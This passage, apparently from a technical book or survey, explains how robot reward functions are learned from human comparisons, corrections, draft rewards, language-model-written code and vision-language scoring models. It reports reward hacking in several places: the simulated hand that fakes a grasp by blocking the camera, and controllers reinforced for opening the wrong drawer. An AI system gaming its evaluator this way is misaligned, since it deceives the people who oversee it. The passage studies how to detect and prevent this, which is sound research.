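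P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two returns, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For the lane car, the difference between parking and crashing is w_c − 60. The model predicts that people choose the parked car half the time if w_c is 60, 88 per cent of the time if it is 62, and 99.3 per cent if it is 65.

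To fit the model, a program looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, which means minimising the sum of −log P over all the answers. If the score is a weighted sum of costs, each answer changes the weights by

w ← w + η(1 − P)(f_rejected − f_chosen)

Here f lists the feature totals of a run, P is the probability the model assigned to the answer before the update, and η is the step size. An answer that already had a high probability changes the weights little. With w_c at 50, the model assigns the choice of the parked car a probability of about 0.00005, so this answer raises w_c by almost the full η. With w_c at 65, the same answer raises it by less than 1 per cent of η.

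With only this one answer, w_c keeps rising, though ever more slowly, unless the program also has some contrary answers or a penalty on large weights. If ten people answer and one prefers the crash, the best fit is a w_c of 62.2, where P is 0.9. That estimate depends heavily on one dissenter, who may have pressed the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. P then can't exceed 95 per cent, so 19 votes out of 20 against the crash are compatible with any w_c well above 60.

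Comparisons between single drives still can't establish a collision weight anywhere near the 200 million from the earlier risk calculation. If people prefer a parked car to one that crashes at the end of a 10-kilometre trip, w_c is above 10,000. Showing that it is above 200 million would require a trip five times round the equator. The engineer could instead ask whether people would accept a given chance of a crash on an ordinary drive, but few are likely to have a firm preference between one in a million and one in 5 million.

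### Choosing which drives to compare

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the program needs to choose them well. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program construct pairs of short simulated drives, with both drives in a pair set in the same traffic situation. The reward had five features: distance from the edge of the road, staying in the lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. The program started with a wide range of possible weights and, after each answer, lowered the probability of those that disagreed with it. Each pair had two possible answers, and the program chose the pair whose less helpful answer should remove the most probability.

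For example, if w_c could be anything from 0 to 200, the best first question compares a parked car with one that crashes after 100 metres, because either answer rules out half the range. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range, answered without error, would narrow it to a width of about 0.2.

Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives more detail on the experiments. When a simulated user answered according to known weights, the program estimated those weights more closely if it optimised the pairs of drives it showed than if it used unoptimised pairs or the best pairs from a fixed set. In a study with real people, each answered ten questions, and they preferred the drives produced by their learned weights to drives from altered ones. But most users ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limited features and simulator. The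 weights may also have stayed similar because they all started from the same reference distribution and ten answers did not move them far.

The selection rule also has a flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues identified in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). No question scores higher under the rule than one that shows the same drive twice. Each answer then has a probability of one half under every set of weights, so either answer halves the probability of every set. The rule counts this as removing half the remaining probability, but the program learns nothing about which weights are right. The rule worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other pair. Even then, the two options could be almost indistinguishable. For a household robot that could move at any speed up to 10 metres per second, the rule might select a question about whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

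Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is high when even someone with definite preferences would find it hard to choose. Two identical drives score 1 bit on both terms, for a gain of 0. If half the possible weights make one answer certain and the other half make the opposite answer certain, the question scores 1 and 0, for a gain of 1 bit. This rule sped up learning in simulations, and people who used it, including with a real Fetch robot, found its questions easier. If each question also places a burden on the user, such as the time it takes, the program should stop once no question's gain outweighs its burden.

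### A backflip from 900 comparisons

These methods still need an engineer to choose the features. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that assigns a reward to each step, and fitted it with the same Bradley–Terry formula. People compared clips one to two seconds long and usually took three to five seconds per comparison. Meanwhile, the controller trained on the current reward network and produced new clips to compare.

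Training on a reward inferred from 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. In OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers say they spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip. This suggests comparisons can save labour, but it is an anecdote about one movement, and the researchers supplied the comparisons themselves.

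In one test, the researchers trained the network to predict the exact total reward of each clip instead of which clip had the higher total. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse than using comparisons, even though the totals contained more information. They think this is because the rewards varied too much in size for the network to predict easily. On the Atari games neither method was consistently better.

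The timing of the questions mattered too. When the network learned only from comparisons collected at the start, it captured part of the task, and the controller exploited what it had missed. In the game Pong, some controllers learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. Asking about new clips throughout training fixes this, just as regular queries fixed the success classifier described earlier. The program chose pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

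The comparisons still required someone to specify the task. For the one-legged robot, the paid raters' written instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved farther to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. These instructions are already a reward function in English, and no fixed weights can exactly express their strict priority of distance over height. For a four-legged robot, the instructions put standing upright first, and training on the human answers worked better than training on the same number of answers computed from the true reward. The backflip is better evidence that people can specify a task by recognising it, since nobody had a formula for it beforehand.

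### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's post also describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have a grip. The people comparing clips preferred the ones showing this apparent grasp, and the reward model learned to predict their preference.

Here the loophole was in the human judgement, not in a formula. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, because the raters would have kept approving it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. A second camera or a touch sensor in the hand might also have worked. A person's judgement based only on a camera image is still a measurement, and optimisation can exploit its weaknesses.

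### Separate questions on real robots

Researchers now apply preference learning to physical arms and to tasks that last much longer than two seconds, where a single overall choice becomes ambiguous. If one way past the lane car's obstacle is faster and another is safer, a person may have no clear preference, and two people may choose differently because they care about different things. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better run on each. A single reward model takes the video and the name of a quality and outputs a score for that quality. Because the model processes ordinary language, it can score "fast" and "speed" in much the same way.

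They don't add the scores up, because they expect a single total to be easier to exploit. Instead, the controller learns to reproduce recorded runs, each labelled with its scores, and the user then asks for a run with high scores. This avoids the trial-and-error algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used on simulated robots, which needs too many attempts to use on a real robot. The method can also combine qualities that never occurred together in the data. In one simulated task, the recordings show a robot putting a nut on the left peg quickly and on the right peg slowly, and the aim is to put it on the right peg quickly.

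The method outperformed sparse rewards and single overall preferences by 38 percentage points across four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two simulated ones. Such a large gain from changing the feedback supports Torne and colleagues' description of reward design as "a central bottleneck for autonomous robot policy improvement". However, judging a pair of runs on four qualities produces four answers instead of one, so part of the gain may come from having more feedback.

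Other recent work changes who gives the preferences or when they are collected. *SPEAR* (2026) has a vision-language model compare pairs, and selects pairs that the model can probably tell apart. This is close to Bıyık and colleagues' idea of asking easy questions. *OHP-RL* (2026) collects a preference whenever a person steps in to correct a robot arm during training. It uses these preferences to guide the controller directly, alongside the ordinary task reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward model for them.

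### A push on the arm

A person can correct a robot by pushing it. Most robots that tolerate a push yield for a moment and then return to their original plan, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treated the push as evidence that the robot was planning with the wrong cost function. If someone presses down on an arm carrying a cup high above a table, the arm should stay lower for the rest of the task.

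The push lasts only a moment, so the program first has to estimate the whole path the person wanted. It does this by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths and updates the cost weights:

w ← w − α(f_corrected − f_planned)

The number α sets the step size. The update is nearly the same as for a comparison, except that the person supplies the better path instead of choosing it. The weight on a feature falls if the corrected path has more of that feature and rises if it has less. The robot then replans with the new weights while still moving.

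The update assumes that the person pushed because of something the features measure. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied what happens when this assumption is wrong in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). Suppose the lane car has a deviation weight of 5 and no feature for children. It plans the tight swerve round a child, and the passenger pulls the wheel to make the wide one, which adds 6 to the deviation. With α = 0.5, the deviation weight falls from 5 to 2. A second such correction takes it to −1, so driving off centre on an empty road now lowers the car's cost.

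A wide swerve in a demonstration causes the same error, but an error from a push affects the robot's behaviour immediately. Bobu and colleagues address this by checking how well the known features explain the push. Their program calculates the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, or in a direction the features don't account for, the program treats the push as meant for something else and hardly changes the weights.

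This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the passenger would still have to pull the wheel at the next child because the robot hasn't learned the right one. In later work, which Torne and colleagues cite, Bobu's group had people explicitly teach the robot the missing features before combining them into a reward.

### A draft reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function is also giving evidence about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that engineers write a reward with certain situations in mind and check it only there. The robot should therefore trust it in those situations and doubt it elsewhere. Their model says that an engineer with true weights w writes a given draft with probability

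P(draft | w) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the draft produces in the test environment)

A high β means the engineer is good at writing rewards. Inverting this formula gives a probability for every possible set of true weights. Weights that would have led to the same behaviour in the tests are about equally likely, whichever of them the engineer wrote. The exact calculation is usually too hard, but the program can approximate it by working out how the robot would behave in the tests under the draft, then applying maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the engineer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

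Suppose the engineer's draft for the lane car has w_p = 1, w_d = 5 and w_c = 0, and all the test roads have room to swerve. The car passes every test, but these weights made it drive into the barrier in the previous section. It would also have swerved in the tests with a w_c of 50 or 1,000. The table shows the cost of hitting the barrier and of stopping short of it under each of these values of w_c.

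| Option | w_c = 0 | w_c = 50 | w_c = 1,000 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the barrier | −60 | −10 | 940 | 940 |
| Stop at 50 metres | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

A planner that minimises the worst-case cost stops. Averaging over the possible weights would also work here, but in general that amounts to planning with one average set of weights, so it ignores the uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The draft reward told a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt to grass, and the map used to test the draft contained only those kinds of ground. On a new map, 5 per cent of the cells were lava, which the draft did not mention. A robot that took the draft literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious one avoided it much more reliably. The cautious robot also did better when lava looked like the target to one of its two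 sensors, heading instead for the target on which both sensors agreed.

The researchers then removed the lava feature and described each cell by 50 raw measurements. The cautious robot still avoided lava if the draft scored the raw measurements directly. All the methods did much worse if a classifier first had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. This is a serious limitation, since many real robots have such a classifier between the sensors and the score.

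A cautious robot also needs a reference point for measuring reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every path doesn't normally change which path is best, but if the constant differs between the possible weights, it can change which path has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behaviour in the test environment, which in effect makes the robot prefer what is familiar when it is unsure.

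The robot therefore avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, even a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it ask the engineer about unfamiliar things instead of avoiding them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the program ask the engineer to choose between possible reward functions. The Lavaland experiments show that the robot can cope with a draft that leaves something out. They involved no human designers, so they don't show that real engineers make mistakes in the way the formula assumes.

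### One draft for each environment

An engineer usually tunes one reward on several test environments at once, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. A program then combines these drafts by looking for weights under which each draft's behaviour is good in the environment it was written for. It applies the previous formula to each draft, multiplies the resulting probabilities, and plans with the average of the weights that remain likely.

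The lane car shows why averaging the drafts themselves would not work. On the road with the obstacle, the engineer's draft of w_d = 5 and w_c = 0 makes the car swerve correctly. On the road with the barrier, a draft of w_d = 50 and w_c = 20 makes it stop correctly. Neither draft works on the other road. Their average, w_d = 27.5 and w_c = 10, makes the car stop at the obstacle instead of swerving, and gives stopping at the barrier the same score as hitting it.

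The drafts are compatible, though, when treated as evidence. The first road requires w_d to be below about 8.3, and the second requires w_c to be above 10. If all weights from 0 to 100 were equally likely beforehand, and we treat these limits as strict, the remaining weights average about w_d = 4.2 and w_c = 55. With those weights, the car swerves on the first road and stops on the second.

Ratner and colleagues ran two main user studies with people recruited online, comparing separate rewards for each environment with a single reward for all of them. In the first, 30 people set weights for a robot crossing five grid maps. In the second, 60 people set them for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods, moving sliders until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. Writing separate rewards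 took 51.4 per cent less time on average. In new environments, the resulting behaviour had 69.8 per cent less regret, meaning the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan. People also rated the separate method 84.6 per cent easier to use.

Some of this improvement could come from the statistical inference rather than from splitting up the work. To check, the researchers treated each person's single reward for all the environments as evidence about the true one. This reduced the single reward's regret, but the separate rewards still did better.

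Further grid studies found smaller gains. Across sets of environments that varied in size and difficulty, designing separate rewards took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two kinds, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, the designer had to balance every kind in every environment. The saving in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

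The studies gave every participant the right path to aim for. Ratner and colleagues did this to measure regret against a known reward, but it meant that participants didn't have to decide what the robot should do, which is part of an engineer's job.

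## Using language and vision models to write or assign the score

Comparisons, corrections and drafts take a person's time, so researchers have tried to hand some of this work to large pretrained models in two ways. A language model can write the reward function as program code, which runs on the simulator's measurements like any hand-written formula. A vision-language model can take a video of a run and the robot's instruction as input and output a score. Reward code still needs something to measure the offset or detect the collision, so it mostly suits simulators. A model that scores video needs only a camera, which makes it attractive for real robots, but an engineer can't read its scoring rule.

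### Writing the reward as code

The best-known reward writer is the one that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on the language model GPT-4. It works in a loop:

1. The language model receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists the available measurements, such as joint angles and object positions. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
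2. A learning algorithm trains a controller with each function that runs, and a separate fitness function measures how well each controller does the task.
3. The program keeps the reward function with the highest fitness and summarises its training in text, listing the fitness and the value of every reward term at regular intervals.
4. The language model reads this summary and writes 16 revised versions.

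The search lasts five rounds, and the researchers repeated it five times for each task, which makes up to 400 training runs.

The lane car shows why the summary lists each term. Suppose the first draft has w_p = 1, w_c = 50 and w_d = 20, and the fitness is 1 if the car reaches the end of the road without a crash and 0 otherwise. A good optimiser stops the car at 50 metres, for a cost of −50. The fitness of 0 shows only that the draft failed, but the separate terms show a progress of 50, no collision and a deviation of 0 throughout, which suggests that the lane penalty is keeping the car from swerving. If the language model cuts w_d to 5, swerving lowers the cost to −70, the car arrives and the fitness rises to 1.

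Ma and colleagues give a similar example for a robot hand that has to rotate an object. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so as printed it rewarded the hand for staying away. The revised version rewards closeness, rewards small rotation errors more sharply and penalises spinning the object too fast. When they left the individual terms out of the summary, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 functions each also worked better than 32 first drafts.

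On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, they report that these rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83 per cent, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, since they describe the result on 24 tasks as "exceeds or performs on par". The benchmarks' creators had tuned the learning settings to suit their own rewards, which favoured the human designers, but the search favoured GPT-4 because it could try hundreds of functions per task and keep the best.

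When the search started from a human-written reward, good or bad, it found a better one. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which experts struggled to set four numbers.

### The loop's outside measure of success

The loop can't start without a fitness function, which someone other than GPT-4 has to write. For 20 of the 29 tasks, it was the benchmark's own yes-or-no success test. On those tasks, the goal was already specified, and GPT-4 was shaping a correct sparse reward so that a particular algorithm could learn from it.

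Any fault in the fitness function affects the result. For instance, if the lane car's fitness is its success rate over 1,000 test drives, the loop has no basis for choosing a collision weight of 200 million over one of 1,000.

A person's comments can replace the fitness function. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting runner to the best one found automatically, although it was slightly slower. Its gait was steadier, a quality the original fitness function had not measured.

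*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups Eureka with two other early systems, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards. Text2Reward also writes dense reward programs and refines them using human feedback. Language to Rewards uses the reward to connect a language model to a planner that controls the robot. Another survey, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), describes reward code as useful because engineers can read it, compare versions line by line and keep a record of what they asked the robot to optimise. They can also run the sanity checks described earlier on the code before training.

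### Later reward writers

Several successors keep the loop and change how it searches or what feedback the model gets. In *STRIDE*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to a simulated humanoid with 16 joints that had to sprint over flat, wavy and randomly uneven ground. They used the smaller model GPT-4o mini, with three rounds of ten reward functions and a predefined fitness function. They report an average improvement over Eureka of about 250 per cent, but their detailed results are less clear. STRIDE scored three times as high as Eureka on the wavy ground. On the uneven ground, its score was about 250 per cent of Eureka's, which would be an improvement of 150 per cent. They did not test a physical robot.

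*RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree of reward functions. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, starts from a simple template with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for the remaining distance. The language model then fixes weaknesses in individual functions and combines the strengths of different ones. For feedback, *RDA* (2026) visually examines the trained robot's movements to work out which part of the task went wrong, whereas Eureka's summary contains only numbers. RDA still takes its success condition from the simulator's code.

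Those training runs take a lot of compute. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids them by having a model write the controller's code directly, watch one attempt, and rewrite the code. This method needs no reward function for training and adapts faster, but its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

A recent comparison suggests that writing better reward code is not always the best use of a strong model. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to teach 19 skills to four simulated robots. In a Eureka-style baseline, the model revised only the reward. In a second version, it first generated a reference motion for the robot to imitate. The full system, RoboForge, let the model revise the motion, the reward or both after watching the trained robot. Fifty-seven people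 rated the results, giving average scores of 2.10 for the baseline, 3.60 for the second version and 3.97 for RoboForge.

The baseline was weak because it tried only two rounds of two reward functions, while Eureka's original search tried five rounds of 16. It is more telling that GPT-6 Astra, when given no instructions about method, chose to create a reference motion for 16 of the 19 tasks. Its results had an average rating of 3.61. Human engineers similarly replaced long reward tables with recorded motion.

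Revising the reference motion can also fix problems that changing the reward weights would not. For a high-stepping walk, the first reference motion lifted two feet at a time, and the trained robot's rear legs kept giving way. The model revised the motion to lift one foot at a time and shift the body's weight, and the new motion still matched the description.

### Scoring a video from one to five

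RoboForge's agent decides for itself whether a simulated run looks right, and that judgement could replace the fitness function. On a real robot, where no simulator reports the position of a drawer, a vision-language model could be even more useful. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark to find out how well these models judge real robots, and trained two of their own, RoboReward 4B and 8B, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model sees a video and an instruction and gives the end of the run a level:

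| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | The result meets every requirement |

They chose levels of progress after a test in simulation. Robots trained on a model's progress estimates learned nearly as well as robots trained on the true success signal, but robots trained on a model's predictions of only success or failure did much worse. Five levels were as useful as a continuous scale, and people can label them more consistently.

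Training such a model requires examples of failure, but large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes. Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing existing videos with new instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. Another model checked the new labels against the rubric, and a person checked every example in the final test set. They also used real failures from RoboArena, which human evaluators had scored.

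Without these artificial failures in training, the 4B model's average error on the benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 levels. The error hardly changed on RoboArena's real failures, presumably because the training data still included similar ones.

The benchmark has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it. The table gives the average error, in levels, for six of them.

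| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B had an advantage because the same relabelling and clipping process produced both its training data and much of the test data. GPT-5 mini came within 0.03 of a level of it without that advantage. The general models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

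The errors behind these averages vary widely between settings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B's was 1.39 on a two-armed robot. An engineer therefore has to test a reward model on the robot and camera it will be used with.

### Training a robot on the model's scores

Lee and colleagues also checked whether lower error in a reward model leads to better robot controllers. In simulation, they trained controllers using versions of a reward model saved at different stages of its training. The more accurate versions produced more successful controllers, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports using the benchmark to compare models, although versions of one model probably differ less in the kinds of mistakes they make than models from different developers do.

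They then fine-tuned a pretrained controller on a real arm, using the same learning algorithm with three different sources of reward. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 5% | 10% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

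The order matches the benchmark. On the monkey task, though, the robot succeeded 15 times out of 20 (75 per cent) with human rewards and 10 times (50 per cent) with RoboReward, a gap that chance could easily produce. RoboReward's lead over Gemini, 10 successes to 2, is more convincing. Because only the source of the reward changed, the result with human rewards is also direct evidence on the bottleneck claim.

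### Learning from failed runs

Many reward models learn progress from expert recordings by assuming that it rises steadily with time, so the halfway point of a video gets a label of 0.5. This assumption doesn't work for failed attempts. A lane car that crashes at 60 metres has covered 60 per cent of the road, but few people would say it had done 60 per cent of the task, though they could easily say that the swerve was better than the crash.

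*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on expert videos and on pairs of videos. From an expert video, the model learns to predict progress at each frame and whether the task is complete. From a pair, it learns to predict which video better carries out the instruction. The training set has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. Each comparison pairs a success with a failure, a correct video with one of a different task, or a video with a version that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

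Liang and colleagues tested the effect on 976 new recordings from three institutions. One measure, Kendall's τ, compares the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful runs with the true order. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

| Training | Agreement with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ | Score gap between success and failure |
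|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The second column barely changes, so a test using only successful videos would have missed nearly all the improvement. RoboReward 4B and 8B had τ values of 0.50 and 0.47. In one recording, a robot carrying a marker to a pen holder dropped it on the way. Robometer's progress estimate fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high.

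On a real arm, training with Robometer raised a pretrained controller's success from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20 to 70 per cent, while RoboReward left it at 20. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the run early and reinforced the error.

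### Progress, completion or comparison

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models from the same vision-language model. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one predicts whether the task is complete, and one identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal. They used each model to fine-tune a controller on simulated tasks.

| Reward | Success rate |
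|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 55.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison of frames | 56.6% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

In the same set-up, Robometer reached 57.4 per cent and RoboReward 8B 53.4 per cent. Such small differences are weak evidence about which model is best, because each figure comes from a single trained controller. Even the simulator's reward added only about five points, so the test left little room for any reward model to help. The poor result for the sum illustrates that scores on different scales don't necessarily combine well, whether formulas or neural networks produce them.

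Rewarding a robot at every step for its estimated progress also carries the familiar risk of discouraging it from finishing. If success ends the run, a robot that hovers at 0.9 progress can collect more total reward than one that completes the task. Robometer's published training recipe applies a penalty at every step, which encourages the robot to finish.

Speed also affects the choice of reward. The model took about a third of a second to give a progress or completion score, but about seven seconds to make a comparison because it first wrote out its reasoning. The team therefore requested a score every ten steps and reused it for the steps in between.

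On real robots, they used the progress model more cautiously. They recorded 60 runs per task, scored them afterwards, and trained the controller to copy the best ones. Success rose on all four tasks, for instance from 38 to 57 per cent for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and from 8 to 88 per cent for pulling a tissue from a box. With scores from the original vision-language model, success on the tissue task reached 95 per cent, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47 to 18 per cent, which shows that training on bad scores can be worse than no further training.

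### Rewards that come too early

A robot that learns by trial and error will find a reward model's mistakes, as with the image classifiers described earlier. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to detect success. The model often signaled success too early. During training, the reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

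Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training starts. A person records a few demonstrations, as few as three, and marks when the task is complete. The program cuts each recording into clips that end at different moments, so most clips show unfinished work. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it raises

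(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

The second weight is tiny because false successes do the most harm, as with Singh and colleagues' classifier. For a task in which the arm puts a can in its place, the judge given the original instruction accepted 26.1 per cent of the unfinished clips and all of the finished ones, for a total of 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8 per cent of the finished ones, for a total of 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would be useless for training, yet its total would be almost as high, at 1.000. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times and keep the best result.

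The new instructions tend to describe what success looks like, such as a white mug standing fully under the coffee machine, and list small errors to ignore. Some describe the scene incorrectly but work well with the model used as the judge. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper changes how the stick appears to the model.

Controllers trained with the new instructions did up to 40 percentage points better in simulation. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as controllers trained with a hand-defined success test. However, the false-positive rate of zero applies only to the few demonstrations that the program used to choose the instruction. Those clips show a competent person or program partway through the task, so they contain none of the odd behavior an untrained robot might produce, including performing the right action on the wrong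 object.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied that failure in *CriticHack*. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting controller opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of runs, and in 14.1 per cent it pulled the upper drawer further out instead. The researchers then fine-tuned the controller with different rewards and measured the outcomes from the simulator's own record of the drawers.

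| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure of the task | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Tracking true success separately from the reward, as is usually advised, would not have exposed the problem, because both rose. The problem also appeared on a real arm. With 120 trials per reward, the starting controller opened the wrong drawer 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's measure.

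Testing the reward model's accuracy beforehand would not have helped much either. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the starting controller's runs, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85 per cent of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, the figure is only 54 per cent, barely better than chance. But these make up only about 17 per cent of all failures, so the average mostly reflects the others, which Robometer scores below the success about 91 per cent of the time (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

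When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It seems to detect that the task is to open a drawer, but not which drawer. Liang and colleagues had criticised RoboReward for much the same mistake.

### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues' explanation starts from a common way of fine-tuning, in which the optimiser seeks reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting controller. If the penalty has strength β, the best new controller produces each trajectory τ with probability

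π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

Here π₀(τ) is the run's probability under the starting controller and r(τ) is its score. Training therefore shifts probability from low-scoring runs to high-scoring ones. When β is large, the controller changes only a little, and a type of outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average for the alternative runs.

In the drawer task, successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so the remaining failures must average about 0.18. In a rough calculation where every run gets the average score of its type and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17 to 30 per cent of runs, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14 to 23 per cent, and other failures fall from 69 to 47 per cent. The measured shares after training were 27 per cent successes and 25 per cent wrong-drawer failures. A bad outcome can become more common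 even if every success scores higher, as long as the robot's other failures score much lower.

The prediction depends on which competing runs are used for comparison. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave another cube alone. The starting controller chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mainly replaced correct ones. In one of three arrangements, wrong stacks averaged a score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase. They rose from 20 to 69 per cent of runs. In the other two arrangements, the rule predicted no increase, and training eliminated wrong stacks.

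Engineers can use this as a check before training. They record the starting controller's runs, label the successes and the wrong-object failures, score them all with the reward model, and compare the two groups' average scores. The check took 120 to 512 runs in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training session. The prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made in advance. But the check covers only the failures someone has thought to label, and the rule about averages is exact only for small changes. Under strong optimisation the highest scores matter most, and if wrong-object runs get those scores, true success can fall.

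### Resetting the other objects

Once the check has flagged a reward, training more gently only delays the problem. Luo and colleagues instead remove the robot's credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, their program copies the final scene, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders new images and has Robometer score those. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show the drawer closed, and the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

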